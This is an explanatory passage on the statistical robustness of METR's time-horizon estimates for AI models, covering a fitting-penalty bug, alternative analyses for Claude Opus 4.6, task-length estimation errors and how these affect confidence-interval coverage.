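Resampling can't reveal an error that is present in every resample. Until March 2026, METR's software contained a penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The March note also reports results for other choices that seemed equally reasonable. The table shows some of these results for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

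| Analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours |

The second row is a clear sign of a misspecified model, because giving Opus 4.6 better results shortens its estimated horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% point at the far end, where few tasks constrain it.

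The length correction addresses an error that all models share. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those with overestimated lengths, which makes models near the end of the range look more capable than they are. To gauge the effect, METR adds further noise to the lengths, observes how much the horizon grows, and extrapolates back to no noise. METR stresses that the result is very uncertain and that the true reduction in the horizon could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Using the same method, METR finds that the errors had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so they may also make recent progress look faster than it was.

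METR notes that most of the alternatives stay inside the published intervals. This suggests that the differences are fairly small, but it doesn't mean that the intervals allow for them. Suppose the correction is right and the true horizon is 36% lower than the standard estimate. If the interval extends by a factor of two each way and the estimate's error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the gap is 1.3 standard errors and coverage is about 76%. With four times as many task families and the same errors in their lengths, the interval would be half as wide on that scale and coverage would fall to about 29%.
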